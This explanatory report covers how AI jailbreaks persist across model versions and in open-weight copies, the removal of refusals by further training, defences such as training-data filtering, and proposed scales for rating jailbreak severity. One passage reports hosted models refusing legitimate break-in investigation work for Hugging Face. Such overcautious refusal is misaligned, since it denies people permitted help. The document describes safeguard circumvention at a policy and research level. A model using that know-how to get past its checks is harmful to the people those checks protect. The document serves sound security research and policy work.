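Customers object that quick forced upgrades, the obvious way to get rid of old jailbreaks, break their products. Make, a company whose customers connect apps into automated workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Microsoft instead scheduled automatic upgrades for standard GPT-4o deployments on Azure, which keeps products running but on a model their owners may never have tested. Price matters too. The customer who asked OpenAI about "gpt-5-mini" also wanted to know whether there would be another replacement at a similar cost.

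The objection is strongest for customers whose use carries little risk. A program that sorts invoices gives strangers no chance to type a jailbreak, so replacing its model does nothing for safety. Strangers can type one into a public chatbot on the same old version, so a developer could set different deadlines for the two products. It would have to trust customers' descriptions of their products or check them against the logs.

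Upgrading may not help, since a new version can be easier to jailbreak than the old one. In Franco's tests, Fable 5.1 seemed easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, so a customer forced to switch for safety reasons could reasonably object.

Developers could also repair the old version and release it under a new date, with as few other changes as possible. Many software companies support old products this way, but it may be harder with a language model. The retraining that stopped past-tense jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo also made it refuse many more harmless requests. Customers would still have to test the repaired version, which might break their products as badly as an upgrade would.

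For most jailbreaks, it is better to put the fix in a classifier and let customers keep their weights. Customers then have to accept some new false refusals, and the developer has to maintain filters for models it would rather stop serving. Developers could make this easier by announcing filter changes the way they announce retirements, and by letting customers test a new filter before it starts blocking requests. A dangerous jailbreak might not leave time for that. When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June, customers had hours to find another model, instead of the 60 days they would have had before a planned retirement.

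## Open-weight copies that cannot be recalled

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because it and a few cloud companies ran every public copy. A developer that posts a model's weights for download gives up that control permanently. It can publish a better version later, but it can't change or take back the copies people already have, or see how they use them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't undo the release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models.

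Most safeguards, such as account checks, classifiers and log review, are part of a hosted service, so someone who runs the weights on their own computer doesn't have them unless they install them. Refusal training does come with the weights, but further training can remove it. Only one skilled team needs to do this, because anyone can download the altered copy once it is published.

People who control the weights therefore don't need a jailbreak. But many others use an open-weight model through a hosting company or a product such as a shop's chatbot, where they can only type prompts. A jailbreak matters as much there as on a closed model, and it may be easier to find, since open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise, according to the summary of Davies's talk.

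### DeepSeek's models from R1 to V4-Pro

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The networking company Cisco soon tested it with 50 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, and reported "critical safety flaws", according to ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm*. In May, DeepSeek released a revised version, R1-0528.

That September, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of R1, R1-0528 and a newer model, V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, yet it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US models. The announcement gives no figure for the original R1, but even if R1 had answered every request, R1-0528 would have improved on it by only six percentage points.

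The best record of a single jailbreak across model versions comes from two later DeepSeek models, V3.2 and its successor, V4-Pro. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, took a V3.2 jailbreak that had been posted on social media and tried it unchanged on V4-Pro. V4-Pro refused every harmful request sent without the jailbreak. With it, the success rate was 100% on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and the attack took about 15 minutes. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The researchers don't report how many requests they sent or how they judged the answers, but this result wouldn't count as a successful fix under any reasonable rule.

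Struppek and colleagues present the case as a danger of open weights, because nobody can patch a released copy. That explains why downloaded copies will stay vulnerable, but not why the jailbreak worked in their tests, which they ran through DeepSeek's own API. DeepSeek could have stopped the public jailbreak when it trained V4-Pro, or by adding a filter when it set up the service, but the jailbreak still worked.

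Other developers have done better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), testers sent the model 30 malicious hacking requests, both on their own and inside the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so this resistance came from the model and not from Z.ai's filters. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks with no openly malicious purpose, and it helped with all of them. CAISI warns that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

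### How long people kept using R1

The download figures for V3.2 end in May 2026, too soon after V4-Pro came out to show whether people switched. The record for R1 is longer. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests to open-weight models from October to December 2025, up to seven months after R1-0528 came out. The requests went through AI Ping, a service that connects customers with hosting companies. The study counted R1 together with V3, the general-purpose model DeepSeek had released shortly before it. The pair received 32.0% of requests among the 16 model families shown, more than any other family, and V3.2 received about 25%. Twenty-three hosting companies still offered the older pair.

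This is a sample from one service, and R1's own share is unknown. Download counts suggest the same pattern. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists 24.8 million downloads of the original R1 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by May 23, 2026, and 8.8 million of R1-0528. These are totals since release, though, and R1 came out four months earlier. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, because a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people, while an automated test may download the same file every day.

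Lambert and Brand also report that in January 2026, V3 and R1 still handled 31.1% of open-model text on OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to hosts. Their chart groups models by developer, so that figure may include newer DeepSeek versions. The evidence supports saying that R1 stayed in wide use for at least several months after its replacement, but it doesn't give an end date, and there may not be one.

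Even less is known about copies that people run themselves. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year, up to February 2026, for servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. They counted only servers that strangers could reach without a password. Llama 3, a 2024 model on which the DAN prompt still often works, appeared on an average of about 1,400 servers a day and was found on 360 of the 362 days with data. A small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers appeared on an average of about 2,000 servers a day.

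Xu and colleagues also checked whether owners updated Ollama itself after its developers fixed security flaws. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the servers that needed the fix had installed it by the end of the study. Many of the others had disappeared from the internet or moved to a new address. These figures cover updates to Ollama, not to the models, but owners who ignore a flaw that could let a stranger take over their server are unlikely to switch to a newer model just because it refuses more requests.

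### What can still reach released copies

| Measure | Who it can reach | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected release | Operators who switch to it | Operators who keep the old weights |
| Safety classifier offered with the model | Operators who install it, and their users | Anyone who runs the model without it |
| Filtering by hosting companies | Every customer of a host that filters | Customers of other hosts; people who run their own copy |
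| License terms | Companies that worry about lawsuits | Anonymous users; people with altered copies that omit the terms |
| Removal from repositories | New users, and software that fetches the file each time it starts | Anyone with a saved copy or another source |

Outsiders can also release a corrected version of an open-weight model. Ticong reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If the model had been closed, everyone would have had to wait for its developer to fix it. But a safer copy protects only the products whose operators choose it, and Tse and colleagues note that nothing guarantees they will.

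A separate classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is easier to adopt because the operator can keep the old weights. Anyone who runs the model can turn the classifier off, so it is useless against an attacker with their own copy, but it can work well when the operator and the attacker are different people. For example, a shop that puts an open-weight chatbot on its website wants the filter to work, and a visitor who types a jailbreak can't remove it.

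Tse and colleagues regard hosting companies and the sites that distribute models as the main remaining places for control. A host can run the same safeguards as a developer's own service, so one decision can protect many customers. But many companies can host the same model. If 22 of the 23 companies that offered R1 and V3 had blocked a jailbreak, an attacker could still have used the last one. Cloud companies that only rent out computers have a more limited role. Ten of them accounted for 46.69% of the exposed servers that Xu and colleagues observed, weighted by time online, so a few companies could warn many owners, although a warning wouldn't add a filter to the model on an open server.

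Licenses have less effect on deliberate misuse, since someone planning a crime won't be deterred by having to breach a contract. GLM-5.2 is released under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. Even when a license forbids some uses, people often drop the restriction when they upload altered versions of the model. A license could still help indirectly, for example by requiring hosts to run a filter.

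Removing a model from Hugging Face would stop new downloads there and might break products that fetch the file automatically. It would not affect saved copies, which their owners could post elsewhere. Removal would therefore delay a determined attacker by perhaps an hour while inconveniencing many honest users.

Because these measures have such limited reach, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Baptista and Chen reported that the company planned to wait about two weeks while it assessed the model's security and strengthened safeguards. Selected partners got access first, and Z.ai said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. It later published the full weights. Z.ai can enforce the restriction on hacking functions on its own service, but not on people who download the model, unless it left those abilities out of the weights. Still, two weeks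 is long enough to catch an obvious failure such as the one in V4-Pro.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training data

A developer can also try to make jailbreaks less useful by never training the model on the dangerous material. A jailbreak might still get such a model to agree to a request, but the model would lack the knowledge to answer it well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with knowledge related to biological weapons.

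The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They filtered the training text for all but one model. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive subjects. A simple program then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training.

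Both filters dropped every flagged document in the main stage of training. The strict filter did the same in the short final stage, but the milder one sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which let harmless ones back in. This cut the share removed in that stage from 9.4% to 5%. The researchers replaced the removed documents so that all the models trained on the same amount of text. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

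O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover subjects close to weapons work. Always picking the longest answer was enough to score 46%, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on that format, while their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

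The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the sensitive subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores.

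O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Their attack ran for about 17 hours on two chips. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good data, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its documents and questions. That is plausible for a lone amateur but less so for a well-funded group with its own experts.

A more basic limit is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer in front of each question, filtered models also did well. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two defenses worked better together, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied text at once. The researchers note that someone who can find the right document may not need the model. The model would still help if it were much better than its user at turning a document into a working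 plan, which multiple-choice questions don't measure.

Filtering also works better for some harms than others. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to insult people. Hacking is particularly hard to filter out because much of it depends on programming skills that customers want.

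The models in the study were also small and couldn't hold a conversation. R1 has 671 billion weights, nearly a hundred times as many. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, suggests that filtering may work better on larger models. The paper tests a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and the effect on the unwanted subject grew with model size, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, though they consider it safer than relying on safeguards added later.

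In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used filtering and also added steps during the main training that pushed the model away from the unwanted text. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their one-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much retraining text as a model with filtering alone. It isn't clear whether this advantage would hold at the size of a leading model.

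Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The paper treats as an open question whether results from language models carry over to models of this kind. Several leading language-model developers also said in 2025 that they filtered training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

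Filtering training data can't repair weights that are already public. If a developer learns after release that a subject is dangerous, it has to train a new model almost from scratch, and the old model will still contain information about the subject.

### Do old weights become more dangerous?

A jailbreak that works on a fixed set of weights will keep working, so the number of known jailbreaks for an old model can only grow. People also get better at removing refusals, and they can connect an old model to newer search tools. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post about biological risks, describes work on safeguards as a cat-and-mouse game in which new attacks appear as soon as new defenses do. A developer can respond to each attack on a hosted model but cannot add defenses to copies of weights that have already been released.

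This argument matters less for models that were easy to jailbreak from the start. R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests when one common jailbreak technique was used, so later techniques could add very little. The argument applies more to GLM-5.2, which resisted the public jailbreaks of July 2026, but its released weights won't change to resist those of 2027. It also applies to filtered models if somebody finds an easier way to restore what the filter removed.

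However, an old model falls behind newer ones that anyone can download, so an attacker who can choose freely has little reason to use it. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, but CAISI later found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

Closed models are usually ahead of open-weight ones, which gives defenders some time. UK AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading US models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the gap is usually six months and argues that closed models could give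 people warning of dangerous open ones and help them prepare, though it finds misuse by humans more troubling.

The argument that a model becomes less dangerous as it falls behind newer ones is strongest for hacking, where attackers compete with defenders. By the time a model is old, newer models have probably found many of the flaws it can find, and software companies have had time to fix them. But the fixes protect only people who install them. Xu and colleagues saw very few of the out-of-date Ollama servers get updated, and an old model could remain useful for attacking such computers for years.

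Openness also has its clearest benefits in computer security. Willison quotes Hugging Face's account of investigating a break-in to its own systems. Staff first sent the attack logs to leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, and it helped them work out what had happened. If developers could recall open-weight models after a jailbreak, Hugging Face could have lost this tool in the middle of its investigation.

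Both sides' arguments are weak for fraud, harassment and propaganda. An old model can already write a convincing scam message, so it can still do harm after newer models are released. But many other models can write one too, so removing a single old model would hardly reduce the number of scam messages.

The permanence of open weights helps researchers, whatever harm it does. Luo and Han could still test Vicuna in 2026, three years after its release, but outsiders can no longer test most retired versions of Claude. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could study how leaving out part of the training data changes a model's inner workings and behavior. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists tamper resistance and monitoring after release among the unsolved problems, and outsiders can do little work on tamper resistance without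 weights to alter.

Old weights are most worrying for biological weapons. Pathogens remain just as dangerous when better models come out, so a model that contains enough information to help an attacker will always be able to help. An old model adds little risk while newer free models offer the same help. But if developers start leaving this information out of new open-weight models, an attacker's best choice may be an old model that still contains it.

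## Deciding how serious a jailbreak is: the scales proposed in 2026

A developer that still controls its model can respond to jailbreaks, but must decide which reports to deal with first and how fast. For software flaws, security teams often start with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had no such scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic considered Amazon's findings about Fable 5 minor, while officials thought the findings justified an order that took the model offline. A shared scale would have shown whether they disagreed about what the jailbreak could do, how widely it worked, or how many people could use it, though it might not have ended the dispute.

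CNAS proposed four criteria on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Anthropic outlined four of its own on June 30 and published a fuller draft in July. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modeled its scale on CVSS and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking and scores each one on four axes.

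| Axis | Question | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Little that existing tools can't do |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | Many | A single flaw, which scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
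| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It is public, or nearly as easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could produce work that impresses a professional hacker but be usable only by an expert at prompting. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to tell which two.

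The grader adds up the four scores, and the total sets a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

The grader may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: a single output is alarming in itself, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software; the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon; or the jailbreak is worse when combined with others that are not yet fixed.

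Two hypothetical jailbreaks of Alder's September version show why the scale needs this option. The first gets the model to find flaws that only top experts could otherwise find, but it works on only one type of program, takes hours of skilled prompting, and is known only to the person who reported it. The second gets the model to write many kinds of simple attack script, slightly better than those free tools provide, using a single prompt that is posted on a forum. Capability gain has a maximum score of 4, and this example assumes the other axes do too.

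| Axis | Expert jailbreak | Forum jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 12 |

The forum jailbreak scores twice as high, although most security teams would probably worry more about the expert one. A grader could correct this by raising the expert jailbreak's level to reflect what it revealed, but that takes judgment, which a scoring formula is supposed to reduce the need for.

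Adding the scores is still defensible if each point multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, because adding points is then the same as multiplying those factors (log(ab) = log a + log b). But a score of zero would multiply the risk by one, leaving it unchanged. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new would still collect points for being broad, easy and public, so the scale needs a separate rule that stops the scoring in that case.

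### Log4Shell then and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used software Log4j. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* explains that the flaw let attackers run almost any code on an affected system, and estimates that a tenth of all digital assets were vulnerable.

A jailbreak's capability gain score depends on what attackers could already do without it. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have scored high on capability gain. Today the flaw is well known and scanners detect it, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would add no capability and would be rated CJS-0.

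Log4Shell itself has the maximum CVSS score of 10. The two results are compatible because CVSS rates the flaw, while CJS rates what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools. Someone who wants to attack a computer that still has the flaw can use a free scanner instead of a jailbreak.

So a jailbreak can stop being serious without anyone fixing it. It can also become serious again if it works on a more capable model, so a developer would need to rescore old jailbreaks after each release. The ban on lowering a level must apply only within a single assessment, or the Log4Shell example would make no sense.

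By the same logic, Amazon's report on Fable 5 would probably score CJS-0, because weaker models could produce the same results. That score would cover only the outputs in the report, not what someone might achieve with the technique on harder targets.

### Compared with which tools?

Anthropic measures capability gain by comparing a jailbreak with what the attacker already has, which might include scanners, public collections of exploits, or "comparable publicly deployed resources". Other companies' models presumably count too. The choice of comparison matters a lot because a score of zero for capability gain overrides everything else.

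Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools could become circular. Suppose two companies' models can both find a dangerous type of flaw, but refuse to unless jailbroken. If the grader of each jailbreak counts the other jailbroken model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks score zero, even though an attacker with neither would be much worse off. Graders could avoid this by comparing a jailbreak only with what other models do when they haven't been jailbroken. But this would overstate the gain if another model's jailbreak were already public and its developer hadn't fixed it.

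Open-weight models raise a similar problem. Each time somebody releases a more capable one, jailbreaks of closed models add less to what attackers can already do, so their severity scores should fall. The lower scores would be accurate for the closed models, but they could fall even while attackers' abilities grow.

This difficulty predates the scale. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*. The result also depends on who the attacker is. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the think tank CSIS, Musheno describes a gate that a particular person must reach before a particular harm becomes feasible. A model that brings a beginner most of the way to that gate may not help an expert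 at all.

### What CNAS proposes

The four axes from CNAS are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality describes whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one domain, or across several domains. Depth describes whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a task the model carries out over many steps. Unlocks measures how dangerous the resulting content is, and content that is already available to people is rated low. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

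*Jailbreak Evaluation*, an older score from the security company 0DIN, rates a technique from 0 to 10. The number of vendors affected counts for 25% of the score, the number of models for 15%, how well the technique works across subjects for 30%, and how dangerous the output is for 30%.

| Question | CJS | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the result? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Yes, 30% |
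| On how many tasks or subjects does it work? | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, across domains | Yes, 30% |
| Does it work on long tasks? | Partly, under breadth | Depth | No |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly, under diffusion | No |
| Who can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | No |
| How many companies' models does it affect? | No | No | Yes, 40% |

A measure of depth would have helped to describe the UK AI Security Institute's attack on Fable 5, which worked on single questions but not reliably on complete tasks. CJS scores a broad technique higher because it is more likely to cover every step of an attack. But breadth isn't quite the same as depth, since a technique might work on every type of question and still fail when the model has to act for an hour.

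The lack of an axis for the number of affected companies matters for jailbreaks such as Inception, which worked on eight services. 0DIN could give it up to 4 of 10 points for its reach alone. A developer that scores only its own product has no reason to count other companies' products, but an attacker can move to whichever company is slowest to fix the problem. CNAS has no axis for this, but its process includes testing each reported jailbreak on models from across the industry.

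CNAS concentrates on who would assess and respond to jailbreaks, and doesn't give a formula for combining its axes. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would meet model providers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also receive reports, reproduce and assess each attack, share the results within the government and authorize public disclosure. The response would grow with the risk, and the government could also protect likely targets, for example by helping secure computer systems that a jailbroken model might attack.

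This would have been useful in June, when the government could have run Amazon's requests on other models before it issued an order, instead of leaving Anthropic to do so afterwards. But the part about disclosure is less convincing. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so it could have its own reasons to keep an attack secret. Without a fixed deadline like CERT/CC's, an agency that decides when publication is safe might delay it indefinitely.

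### Publishing a jailbreak raises its score

Under CJS, a public technique gets the full score for discoverability. If the person who reported the expert jailbreak of Alder posted it online, its total would rise from 6 to 10, even though the technique and the model were the same. CNAS's diffusion axis has a similar effect, but publishing a usable prompt counts as a step beyond publishing a description of the technique.

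A published jailbreak should score higher than a confidential one, because more people could use it. But this gives researchers an incentive to publish, since doing so can raise the priority of a report that was ranked low while confidential. A developer can also cite the lower score as a reason to keep a jailbreak confidential, and then has less reason to fix it quickly.

The draft is also ambiguous about jailbreaks that are easy to find. Anthropic gives a full score to a technique so easy to find "that it might as well be public", but a 0 to one that takes months of specialist work to find "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. An easy technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential seems to qualify for both scores. The full score makes more sense, because the reporter's silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding it.

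A harder case arose in July 2026, when a researcher said he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. Nobody is known to have published, independently confirmed or fixed it since. Outsiders can't give a claim like this a meaningful CJS level. Without the technique, they can't score the jailbreak's capability gain or ease of weaponization, and they have only the researcher's word for its breadth. Keeping the technique secret would lower the discoverability score, but if the developer doesn't have it either, the developer can't fix the jailbreak.

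How much such a claim matters also depends on the model. On July 29, the testing organization FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it had jailbroken Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but had failed to jailbreak Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A secret universal jailbreak would add little on the first two models, which anyone could already break for that price, but it would be important on the other two. Five days later, however, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

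Reporting a jailbreak doesn't guarantee a response either. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Under the CNAS process, he could have sent the report somewhere else.

### Who does the grading

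A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to grade them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers, and that accepting a report of a universal jailbreak weakens that claim. They add that a record of known risks could help someone sue the company for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest too, since both find jailbreaks or lead people who do. But their complaint that researchers can't see the grading rules is easy to check, and a published scale would partly address it.

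The ban on lowering a CJS level limits a developer's discretion only after the axes are scored. The developer still does the scoring and can close a case by giving capability gain a zero. A skeptical outsider should therefore first check that score and the tools the developer chose for comparison.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rules detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and to let researchers appeal to such an expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics. A company that regularly downgraded jailbreaks would then damage its reputation. In the longer term, they want an independent organization to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and coordinate publication, much as CERT/CC does for software.

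Confidentiality agreements make such checks harder. Anthropic's reward program for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all findings. By contrast, anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 to Anthropic without such an agreement, publish it once the timing is coordinated, and report it to other companies, though Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. An outsider can therefore dispute a CJS score in public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5 rather than to a difference in risk. Secrecy is easier to justify for weapons than for hacking, but even for weapons, companies could disclose that someone found a jailbreak and how long the fix took.

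*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies set hazard levels and independent examiners check the safeguards required at each level. But it would classify whole models, so a developer would still need a way to rank individual jailbreaks.

### Would the scale work for biology?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want developers to agree on similar scales for other catastrophic risks. Several parts of CJS would need to change to cover biological weapons.

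CJS gives its highest capability-gain rating only to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts. This makes sense for hacking, because free tools already help beginners. But in biology, a major worry is that a model could let people without specialist training do what only specialists could do before. Musheno treats it as significantly dangerous in itself when more people become able to cause a harm, and a biology scale would probably have to do the same.

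Breadth would also mean something different in biology. A hacking technique can do more damage if it works on many targets, whereas someone trying to make a biological weapon may need only one weapon but has to complete every step of making it. A biology scale could therefore measure how much of one complete project the jailbreak covers, instead of how many projects it could start.

The comparison with existing tools is also harder. A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer and see within minutes whether it works. Nobody can responsibly test instructions for a weapon that way, so graders have to rely on expert opinion or checklists. 0DIN scores answers about anthrax by checking for expected steps and technical values, and accepts only submissions that score at least 70%. An answer could include every expected step and value and still be wrong, or add nothing to what is already in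 a textbook.

A fall in a jailbreak's score would also be less reassuring than a fall in a software vulnerability's score. Once every scanner detects Log4Shell, defenders can easily find it and repair it. Once dangerous biological information is public, a jailbreak that reveals it adds less to what attackers can already learn, but defenders have no equivalent way to repair the problem.

### From Anthropic's draft to an industry proposal

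Anthropic's September statement about "critical severity" jailbreaks used the scale but covered only its top level. With counts for every level and the axis scores, readers would learn much more, including how many reports Anthropic had closed at zero.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating similar to CVSS, based on capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, as reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's four axes. If the Forum's members adopt the rating, a "high" at OpenAI could mean roughly the same as a "high" at Anthropic, which would address one of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints. A shared scale wouldn't address self-grading, because the companies whose models are rated also run the Forum.

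Resilient Cyber had warned about this in July and suggested an independent home, such as the security nonprofit OWASP. OWASP was already developing a broader score for AI flaws, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, then at version 0.8. The article's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA, so the project isn't entirely independent of the companies either.

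The article's other warning comes from the history of CVSS. For years, US government agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS score, even though the score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is reachable from the internet. The article cites research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random. CISA has since replaced those rules with a decision process that accounts for such facts. A CJS level could be similarly misused if a developer or a government treated it as a deadline without checking whether anyone was using the jailbreak.

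Resilient Cyber also wants a jailbreak score to reflect what the model can access, since a customer service chatbot and an agent connected to a company's live systems carry very different risks. Access matters most when an attacker manipulates somebody else's agent, and less in the cases CJS mainly addresses, where the attacker is the user and wants the model's help against a target elsewhere. A company that deploys agents would therefore need to make its own assessment even after the developer published a level, and Resilient Cyber expects that most companies won't.

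## What it can mean to call a jailbreak fixed

Two people who both call a jailbreak fixed may mean different things. When a company fixes a flaw in ordinary software, people can usually agree on what happened, because programmers changed particular lines of code and the company released the result under a new version number. A jailbreak fix is usually harder to identify. Nobody can point to the part of a model that makes it answer a role-play prompt, and a developer can change a classifier without giving the model a new version number.

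### Remediation and mitigation

CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* distinguishes two responses to a security flaw, using definitions from the US Department of Defense. Remediation eliminates the vulnerability, while mitigation decreases its impact "without reducing or eliminating the vulnerability", for example by switching off the affected feature. CERT/CC prefers remediation in nearly all cases and treats mitigation as temporary.

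FIRST, the international association of security response teams that maintains CVSS, defines "remediation" more broadly than CERT/CC does. Its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), which adapts its definitions from an ISO/IEC standard, uses the term for any patch, upgrade or other change that either removes or mitigates a flaw. A developer that puts a classifier in front of a vulnerable model could therefore call the jailbreak remediated under FIRST's definition but only mitigated under CERT/CC's.

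Some jailbreak fixes fit neither CERT/CC's definition of remediation nor its definition of mitigation. For example, retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo against past-tense requests made that attack work far less often. This isn't remediation, because the weakness remains, or mitigation, because the retraining reduced the weakness itself and not just its impact. A classifier fits the definition of mitigation better, but CERT/CC expects a mitigation to last only until the full fix arrives, and for most jailbreaks no full fix is coming. The scale in CERT/CC's *Remediation Level*, which comes from CVSS, has a similar problem. Its "official fix" is a complete solution from the vendor, and its "temporary fix" is an official stopgap. A jailbreak classifier is usually neither, because it is official and permanent but incomplete.

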